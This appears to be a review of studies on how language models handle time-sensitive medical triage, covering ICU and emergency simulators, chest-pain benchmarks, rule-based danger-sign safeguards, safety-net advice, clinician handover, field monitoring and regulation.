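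Models also stop too soon in other tests. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) marks the step at which the evidence in a case becomes sufficient for a diagnosis. Kimi K2.6 gave its diagnosis more than two steps too early in 34% of cases and more than two steps too late in 3%. Claude Opus 4.8 was too early in only 7% of cases, but it gave no diagnosis in 60%.

In an emergency, however, doctors may need to act before they have enough evidence for a diagnosis. A patient in septic shock needs antibiotics before anyone knows which infection is responsible. A test that rewards waiting for enough evidence could penalize the safest decision unless it scores treatment separately from diagnosis.

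### Labels from physicians who knew the full course

To judge decisions made hour by hour, researchers need a correct answer for each hour. Hospital records show only what the doctors did, which may have been wrong. For *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had senior intensive care physicians review 94 patients' full stays and then label 930 half-hour periods. At least two physicians labelled each period, and the researchers dropped periods on which the physicians disagreed. For each period, the models saw only what had happened up to that time.

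For each period, the physicians recorded whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, which problems needed attention, what should happen within the next hour, and which actions would be dangerous. They also rated 2,196 actions that the original doctors had taken, judging 72% best practice, 22% acceptable and 5% potentially harmful. One in ten periods contained at least one potentially harmful action, though some of these actions may look wrong only in hindsight.

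The models did badly on the most basic question, whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating. Given the patient's full history up to each period, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each answered correctly in about 30% of periods, compared with 33% for random guessing. With a system that kept separate notes on recent readings, trends and critical events, Gemini reached 46% and GPT-5.4 only 31%. Scores below chance suggest that the models and the physicians systematically disagreed about what counts as a change. Shen and colleagues also found that models kept early interpretations of a patient after later evidence had contradicted them.

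The note-keeping system made GPT-5.4 more useful but also more dangerous. The share of periods in which at least one of its top five recommendations matched the physicians' rose from 40% to 68%, but the share of its recommendations that matched an action the physicians had warned against also rose, from 30% to 47%. A program matched the recommendations by comparing the meaning of short phrases, so it may have wrongly counted a cautious dose of fluid as a match for a warning about too much fluid. Even if the true figure is much lower than 47%, a doctor would have to check every suggestion, which could delay urgent treatment.

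### A simulated emergency department

Unlike records or hindsight, a simulator can show what would have happened if a doctor had acted an hour later, because its patients respond to what the model does. In the Clinical Environment Simulator, which Luo and colleagues introduced in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, a language model is the only physician in an emergency department for a six-hour shift. Twelve patients arrive at different times, and the department has four beds, six nurses, one laboratory analyser and one of each kind of scanner.

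The shift consists of 72 turns of five simulated minutes. At each turn, the program does the following:

1. It brings in any patients who are due to arrive.
2. It gives free beds to patients in the queue.
3. It carries out the model's orders, as far as staff and equipment allow.
4. It updates every patient's vital signs.

Each patient also has a severity class, which determines how long they can safely go without treatment:

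| Class | Examples | Time before deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Mundane | – | Never deteriorates |
| Moderate | Pneumonia, sepsis without shock | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Severe | Shock from blood loss, bleeding in the skull | 30 to 60 minutes |

The program picks the exact time at random within the range and hides it from the model. Until then, the vital signs vary around their starting values, so a patient who is about to collapse can look stable. If the model hasn't completed the necessary treatment by that time, the patient starts to deteriorate, but completing it later stops the decline. A severe patient whose vital signs become bad enough needs resuscitation, which occupies the physician for 20 to 30 minutes while everyone else waits.

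Test results take time too. A bedside ultrasound takes 5 minutes, an MRI scan 40 and a blood-clotting test 45. Suppose a patient with internal bleeding has a hidden limit of 40 minutes. A full examination takes 10 minutes and a transfusion takes 20. If the model orders the transfusion straight after the examination, it finishes at 30 minutes, within the limit, but if the model waits for the clotting test first, it finishes at 75. If all four beds are full, the model may first have to decide which patient can leave.

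This design tests the harm from delay more directly than the other studies here, but it gives every dangerous illness an uncertain deadline. A model could do well by treating all the sick patients within half an hour, without knowing that the benefit of stroke treatment declines gradually from the start.

### The right diagnosis and late treatment

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the simulator in *Asclepius* to test several agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions over many steps. GPT-4.1 scored each of 120 patients' care from 1 to 5 on the diagnosis, the completion of critical actions, the timeliness of those actions, and where the patient went next.

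| Agent | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Claude Code with tools and a manual (baseline) | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

The baseline agent usually made the right diagnosis but often didn't treat the patient adequately. It gave no treatment for the disease to 19% of the patients it had diagnosed correctly. In one case, the agent recognised a very fast, abnormal heart rhythm and ordered a blood thinner and fluids, but no drug to slow the heart. The patient's pulse rose from 135 to 153, and their oxygen saturation fell from 95% to 86%.

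The baseline agent also became less thorough as the shift went on. In the first two hours, it discharged, admitted or transferred 16% of patients after ordering at most one treatment, compared with 57% in the last two hours. A test with one patient at a time would not show this decline.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the sickest patients got later care, with an average timeliness score 1.13 points below everyone else's. But the way they chose the 20 "severe" patients weakens this evidence, because they used the grader's low overall ratings of the baseline agent's encounters instead of the simulator's severity classes. Patients chosen because an agent handled them badly will tend to have low timeliness scores in that run, and will probably do better in the next run even if nothing changes.

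The Asclepius system added three things to the baseline agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Between shifts, another agent read the records of what had gone wrong and rewrote the manual. A library provided treatment plans and doses for particular conditions. Three helper programs chose the next patient, formed the diagnosis and checked for missing treatments. For the patient with the fast heart rhythm, the checking program found that a drug to slow the heart was missing, and the patient improved.

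Together, these additions raised timeliness from 3.34 to 3.79. However, the researchers had developed the manual on six of the ten shifts. On the other four, with 48 patients, timeliness rose from 3.38 to 3.69. This gain was not statistically significant, but the gain in critical actions was. The rewritten manual had seemed the most useful single addition across all ten shifts, but it was the least useful for timeliness on the four new ones, so some of its contents probably suited only the shifts it was developed on.

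The timeliness score can't exceed 3 if any critical action is missing, so an agent can also raise it by ordering a forgotten drug, without doing anything faster. Each agent worked each shift only once, so another run could have gone differently. Four other language models regraded the baseline and Asclepius runs, and their scores showed similar gains, so the result doesn't depend on one grader. But the comparison includes no physicians, so it can't show whether a doctor alone with twelve patients would have been quicker.

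The simulator's clock stops while the model generates a response. This probably made little difference here, because Asclepius took 118 minutes of real time per shift, or about 1.6 minutes for every five simulated minutes. But a slower system could score well on timeliness and still be too slow for a real department.

### Real chest pain and priced tests

The simulator's patients start from real records, but a language model generates what happens to them next. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents EDBench-CP, a benchmark that returns only results the hospital recorded. It contains 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. The model being tested starts with the triage record and the patient's history, then orders examinations and tests one at a time. Each has a price, such as $15 for an electrocardiogram, $45 for a blood draw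 and $281 for a CT scan of the arteries. The model decides when to stop and give a diagnosis.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 400 of the visits. In 139 of these, the main diagnosis was time-critical, such as a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung or a torn aorta. The models missed between 24% and 45% of those diagnoses. The most accurate model, Qwen3.8-27B, diagnosed about half of the 400 visits correctly and spent a median of only $105, but it missed 30% of the time-critical diagnoses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was slightly less accurate overall but missed the fewest time-critical diagnoses.

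Many errors came from treating a single result as final. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, but the level can take hours to rise, so doctors repeat the test. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one of three available troponin results. They also tended to stop looking once a normal troponin seemed to rule out a heart attack, so they never ordered the scan that would have shown a clot in the lung or a torn aorta. In 45% of the failed cases, the same model also failed when it had the whole record at once, so poor choices of tests don't explain all the failures.

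Four emergency physicians in China did the same task on 307 of the cases. They missed 34% of the time-critical diagnoses, and five of the nine models tested on those cases missed fewer. The physicians were reading machine translations of American records in an unfamiliar program, and their individual miss rates ranged from 26% to 50%, so the comparison is weak evidence that the models are safer than doctors. All the patients had been admitted to hospital, so the test doesn't include the hardest decision about waiting, which is whether someone with chest pain can go home.

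Microsoft's results look much better. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a similar exercise. Their system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests.

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
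|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The journal chose its cases because they were puzzling, and they were written up after the answer was known, so the decisive clue is somewhere in the text. If MAI-DxO orders a test that the original doctors never did, another model invents a plausible result, whereas EDBench-CP returns nothing and still charges for the test. EDBench-CP's real records also have gaps and contradictions, and many of the patients have common illnesses for which the final diagnosis is just "chest pain". MAI-DxO's accuracy shows that a model can investigate a rare disease efficiently, but the score doesn't separate time-critical diagnoses from the rest.

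### Money instead of minutes

Both tests measure the cost of an investigation in dollars. Nori and colleagues say that money also stands in for other constraints, including the time a result takes, but cheap investigations can be slow and expensive ones fast. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of an illness that raises the risk of death by one percentage point for every hour it goes untreated. A repeat blood test costs $45 and takes three hours, and a scan costs $281 and takes half an hour. If both are equally informative, a score based on money favours the blood test. But waiting the extra 2.5 hours for it raises the patient's risk of death by 0.1 × 1 × 2.5 = 0.25 percentage points. The scan costs $236 more, so it is the better choice for anyone who would pay more than about $94,000 to prevent one death.

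In EDBench-CP, a repeat blood test takes no time. A model that orders troponin twice gets the later result immediately, even if the hospital drew that blood six hours after the first sample. Models also can't choose to wait. In 211 of 4,000 runs, models requested something the program couldn't do, and most of these requests were for managing the patient, such as waiting for a repeat measurement, calling a specialist or starting treatment. The benchmark counts these requests as failures to follow its rules, but some may have been medically sound.

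The records already contain the time of every result, so the researchers could add a clock to the test. The program could hold back the second troponin until the hour the hospital drew it, let the model choose to wait, and penalize each hour according to how fast the patient's illness does harm. The records can't show how a patient would have fared with earlier or later treatment, so the hourly penalty would have to come from studies of treatment delay, such as the stroke trials. For sepsis, those studies have found conflicting results, so researchers would need to try several plausible penalties and check whether the ranking of the models changed.

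## Safeguards and monitoring once a model is in use

People already ask chatbots whether they can wait, so developers need safeguards to limit the harm from a model's mistakes and monitoring to find the mistakes that remain. Up to four safeguards could protect a patient with a dangerous symptom: a fixed rule that recognises the danger sign, a reply that opens with what to do, safety-net advice if the reply is to wait, and a clinician who takes over when the risk or uncertainty is high.

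### Fixed rules for danger signs

Noora Health, a non-profit in India, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. Nurses reply, and a language model helps them spot emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model originally compared each message with a list of danger signs and classified it as an emergency or not. Now the model only translates the message and picks out symptoms and context, such as the stage of pregnancy, and 231 rules written by clinicians determine whether it is an emergency. Under these rules, a seizure is always an emergency. For a pregnant woman, burning urination counts only if she also has a fever, and reduced movement of the baby counts only after the first trimester.

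The researchers tested four versions on 427 real messages. In one, the model picked out symptoms but not context, and it did about as well as the final system. The counts for the other three follow from the published rates:

| Version | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides, using a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| Model decides, using the clinicians' rules | 123 | 87 |
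| Model finds symptoms, fixed rules decide | 119 | 73 |

Most of the gain came from writing down the clinicians' rules, since the model caught about as many emergencies when it applied the rules itself. Some of the gain may also have come from extra caution, because false alarms rose.

The main benefit of using fixed rules instead of the model to make the decision is that clinicians can see why an error happened and correct it. In one case, the system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, so the remedy was to widen the rule. But fixed rules can't catch a danger nobody has listed. The system also missed a woman past her due date because that wasn't on the list.

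A chatbot that answers patients directly can run such a check before it replies. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women in India that does this, using fixed triggers and a search for similar descriptions of symptoms. If the check finds a danger sign, the patient gets a message written by experts. Otherwise the model drafts an answer, and a second check can replace the draft with an expert message if the draft suggests a high risk.

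Of 450 test messages, the first check escalated 103 and the second another 160. Together, the two checks missed 31 (11.5%) of the 270 patients who needed care the same day or immediately. The first check alone would have missed at least 167, so a developer who relied only on rules to screen incoming messages would have missed most of these patients. Of the roughly 135 patients who needed immediate care, the system missed four and advised another 14 to seek care the same day, so about one in eight were not told to go immediately.

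A badly designed trigger can fail in the most dangerous cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared less often when a suicidal patient had named a method. In their example, which Lin quotes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the banner appeared for a patient who hadn't thought through how they would do it, but not for one who had thought about taking a lot of pills. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) points out that, in mental-health chatbots, rules that check one message at a time can also miss a risk that shows only across several messages.

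### Putting the instruction to act first

A reply to someone with a danger sign should begin with the action, such as "Call an ambulance now", before any explanation. The evidence for this is indirect. The free-form replies in AcuityBench often put the action further down. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that the model it tested repeatedly failed to make urgent action its main recommendation when there were warning signs. An evaluator who checked only whether the reply sounded urgent could miss this failure. No published study appears to have tested whether putting the action first makes more patients seek emergency care.

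Even a clear instruction may not be enough. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analysed 116,890 completed sessions on the public website of the symptom checker Symptomate. Users chose between a questionnaire and a chat in which a language model interpreted their messages, but the same probability calculations produced the advice in both. A survey at the end asked what they intended to do:

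| Advice | Chat: intended to follow it | Questionnaire: intended to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

The chat may not have caused the difference. Only 31% of chat users and 6% of questionnaire users answered the survey, and people who chose the chat and finished it may have been more committed from the start. Some users were probably just trying the tool out, and the researchers work for the company that makes it. Still, most respondents whom the tool directed to an emergency department did not intend to go. A developer who records only the advice would count every correct instruction as a success, even if the patient ignored it.

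### Safety-net advice

When the right advice is to wait, safety-net advice limits the harm if that advice turns out to be wrong. It can be generic, such as "come back if it gets worse", or it can name a symptom or a deadline. Suppose a 30-year-old man has had a mild stomach ache since dinner. Here are two invented versions of the same advice to wait:

- **Weak:** "This is probably indigestion. Rest, drink plenty of fluids, and see a doctor if it gets worse or you are worried."
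- **Better:** "You can stay at home tonight. Go to an emergency department immediately if the pain becomes severe, moves to the lower right of your belly or spreads to a testicle, or if you faint or can't keep water down. If you still have the pain at 8 tomorrow morning, call a doctor then, even if it is no worse."

The weak version leaves the man to decide what "worse" means, and he may not connect pain in a testicle with a stomach ache. It also sets no deadline, so he could wait for days if the pain stays the same. The better version still depends on him reading it and being able to act, so it would be sensible to ask whether anyone is with him.

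The deadline should depend on how fast the possible illnesses do harm. For the invented disease that adds one percentage point of risk per hour, a check after 12 hours instead of 36 would cut the harm of a missed case by two-thirds, provided the patient went in then. If a twisted testicle were a serious possibility, even 12 hours would be far too long, and the man should go in at once.

Doctors often leave the deadline out too. For *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026) listened to 96 recorded calls with English GPs. The GPs gave safety-net advice in 58 of the calls, and 60 of the 93 pieces of advice didn't specify when to act. *Safety-netting advice documentation in out-of-hours primary care* examined 1,886 consultation records and found that only one in five gave a time by which patients should seek help again if their symptoms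 persisted.

Only four of the 96 calls included anything in writing. A chatbot has an advantage because the patient can reread its advice later. Of the 55 patients who had received safety-net advice and answered a question about it, 38 (69%) remembered getting some. But 13 of the 35 who hadn't received any also said they had, so probably fewer than 69% really remembered.

It is less clear whether the advice prevents harm. Burvenich, Bos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children*, combined studies from 11 countries and found that advice given on paper may lower the odds of a return visit by about a quarter and may also reduce antibiotic use. But fewer return visits are good only if the children who stay at home are recovering, and the review's main outcomes didn't include missed serious illness. Researchers, including Xiao and colleagues,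 have scored whether language models' replies contain safety-net advice, but no published study appears to have tested whether that advice brings patients back in time.

### Handing over to a clinician

A model should hand the conversation to a clinician when the patient may be in danger, or when it can't tell and the patient can't supply the missing information. At Noora Health, a clinician is always involved. Nurses can override the system's decisions, and they ask for missing details, which the system doesn't do.

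This safeguard needs enough staff. If Noora's system flags 18.7% of 50,000 messages a month, nurses have to deal with about 300 possible emergencies a day. Waiting for a nurse delays care, so when the danger is clear, a chatbot should tell the patient to seek emergency care before it passes on the conversation. Handovers triggered by uncertainty are harder to arrange, since many models are as confident in their severe triage errors as in their correct answers. Fixed triggers, such as a missing age or a contradictory answer, may therefore work better than the model's stated confidence, but this is also untested.

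The closest supervision so far was in the Boston clinic study of Google's AMIE (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). Physicians watched the chats and were told to interrupt if the patient might come to harm, became very distressed or asked to stop. They did not have to interrupt any of the 100 chats, but that is compatible with a true interruption rate of up to 3%, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies. The physicians also corrected errors with the patient after each chat, so a patient using the system alone would have less protection.

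*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 Kenyan facilities in which a language model assisted clinicians, who made the decisions. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the model's help and in 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Reviewers judged that no serious adverse event was related to the model. These results are reassuring about the model as an assistant, but all the patients had already reached a clinic, so the trial can't show whether a model can safely tell people to stay at home.

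### What field studies have found

The four studies in the systematic review by Alamoudi and colleagues, published in October 2026, tested rule-based tools with real patients:

| Tool | Comparison | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish website | Nurse's assessment, 877 patients | 17.2% | 29% |
| Canadian waiting-room tablet | Physician's assessment, 581 patients | 2% | 27% (emergency department patients) |
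| Dutch phone app | Telephone nurse's advice, 126 patients | 11% | 8% |
| American COVID-19 tool | Emergency visits within 48 hours | 2 of 16 visitors | Not reported |

Much of the variation comes from how researchers define under-triage. The Canadian researchers counted an error as under-triage only if it could have caused harm. The Finnish researchers reported 17.2% under-triage but still called 97.6% of the assessments safe, because they judged most of the under-triage harmless. The Canadian tool recognised all ten emergencies in its study, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

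In the American service, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The tool may have been too cautious, or the patients may have ignored good advice, found care elsewhere or recovered. These explanations call for different remedies, and the percentage alone doesn't show which apply.

The review's summary table lists adverse events as "not assessed" in all four studies, so patients may still have been harmed even though no study reported a serious adverse event caused by a tool. Rwanda's babyl service alone provided nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023, while the review could combine accuracy results from only 1,303 patients.

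Researchers who look for harm can still easily miss it. A 48-hour follow-up may be long enough to find a missed stroke but too short for an infection that becomes dangerous on the fourth day. Incomplete follow-up hides more harm if the sickest patients are the ones who drop out. If a model misses ten emergencies and 60% of all patients answer a follow-up survey, researchers might expect to hear about six of the ten. But patients who are in intensive care or have died won't answer, so researchers may hear about only one or two. Tan and colleagues analysed only conversations with a completed 14-day follow-up, which is reasonable for judging how well a tool prepares people for appointments but would be a serious weakness in a study of missed emergencies.

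Evidence from language models in routine use is only beginning to appear. Noora Health introduced its new system in June 2026, and by the time of Jagga and colleagues' paper it had triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as wrong, whereas about 38% were wrong in the test set, and they didn't report more missed emergencies than before. The rate may be lower because real messages are easier to classify or because busy nurses leave some wrong flags uncorrected. Jagga and colleagues plan to check the nurses' corrections. They don't yet have data on patients' outcomes but plan to collect them in a randomised trial.

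Jha and colleagues' system would have sent 17 expert messages in response to 781 real questions. Experts reviewed all 17 and agreed with 15. This review can detect needless escalation but not missed emergencies, because any of those would be among the other 764 questions. The chatbot is also in a randomised pilot, but the results so far cover how much people use it, not whether they get care in time.

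### How many missed emergencies could remain hidden

Suppose a service handles 10,000 contacts, 2% of which are emergencies, and a complete follow-up finds that the model missed none of the 200. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of missing none of them is (1 − p)^200, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, we can't rule out a miss rate of 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of emergencies gives nearly the same answer. In a service with a million contacts a year and the same share of emergencies, a miss rate of 1.5% would mean 300 missed emergencies a year.

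| To rule out a miss rate above | Emergencies needed, with no misses | Contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150,000 |

These figures describe the average emergency. If the 200 emergencies were spread evenly over 20 illnesses, there would be only ten of each, and the model could be missing a quarter of the patients with one of those illnesses. The count must also restart with each new version of the model, unless the developer can show that its advice hasn't changed.

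The calculation assumes that someone has identified all 200 emergencies, which is the hard part. Suppose the model tells 8,000 of the 10,000 patients that they can wait, and clinicians follow up a random 500 of these and find no emergencies. Up to 0.6% of the 8,000 could still have had one, which is 48 people, or 24% of all the emergencies. It is more efficient to start with the hospital's confirmed strokes, heart attacks and cases of sepsis, and look up what the model told those patients. This would still miss people who died at home or went to another hospital, so a service should also follow up a random sample.

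### What to record

To make these checks possible, a service needs four kinds of information about each contact:

- **The advice:** the exact words, the time, the model version and any rule that fired. Without these, nobody can find the cause of an error.
- **The action:** what the patient did, and ideally what they had planned to do before asking. A model that told a patient to wait did no extra harm if the patient went in anyway.
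- **The time to care:** the hours from the first message to an assessment and to treatment. A patient who eventually reached hospital may still have lost most of the treatment window.
- **The outcome:** the final diagnosis and any lasting harm or death, collected over a period that suits the illness.

The service should also record age, sex, language and other characteristics, and compare errors between groups. None of the studies in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues made this comparison, though some had collected the data. A health service can link conversations to hospital records, but the maker of a consumer chatbot usually can't, and would have to ask users for permission or work with hospitals.

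Monitoring should cover over-triage too, because needless visits delay other patients. In a simple model of a queue, one doctor treats six patients an hour on average, and patients arrive at random. If 5.4 arrive per hour, the average wait is 90 minutes. If needless referrals raise this to 5.7, the average wait is 190 minutes. About one extra patient every three hours more than doubles the wait, because the doctor has little spare time to catch up. A real department has more staff and treats the most urgent patients first, so the numbers would differ, and most of the extra delay would fall on patients with lower triage levels. Some of those will be seriously ill patients whom a nurse has under-triaged. A service should therefore count the model's needless referrals and compare waiting times at local emergency departments before and after its launch.

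### Which rules apply

As of late 2026, the rules for triage tools depend on the country and on what the developer says the product is for. Symptomate's questionnaire is a class IIb medical device in the European Union, the second-highest of four risk classes. In the United States, according to Marecka and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a general wellness product, a low-risk category. During the study, the company offered the chat version to the public as a non-commercial test version that was not certified as a medical device.

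American law also exempts some software that supports health professionals, if those professionals can review the basis for each recommendation. Noora's traceable rules fit that condition better than an unexplained recommendation from a model would. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, such as a consumer chatbot.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) is expanding a triage tool before anyone has published a prospective study of its safety. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that the tool, My NHS GP, asks patients tailored questions and directs them to a service. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026) reports that it should reach 200,000 patients in its first year and all users of the NHS App by April 2028. The government said that a trial at one practice had cut phone queues by 29%, but that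 figure doesn't measure whether patients got care in time. It is also unclear who would be liable for a mistake. In June 2026, the Medical Protection Society warned that patients could sue doctors and the NHS over errors made by AI tools.

Alamoudi and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for how much evidence a triage tool needs before use. They suggest that regulators should require safety results for different patient groups before and after approval. They also suggest that health services should collect reports of near misses from triage tools, as they already do for other incidents in primary care.
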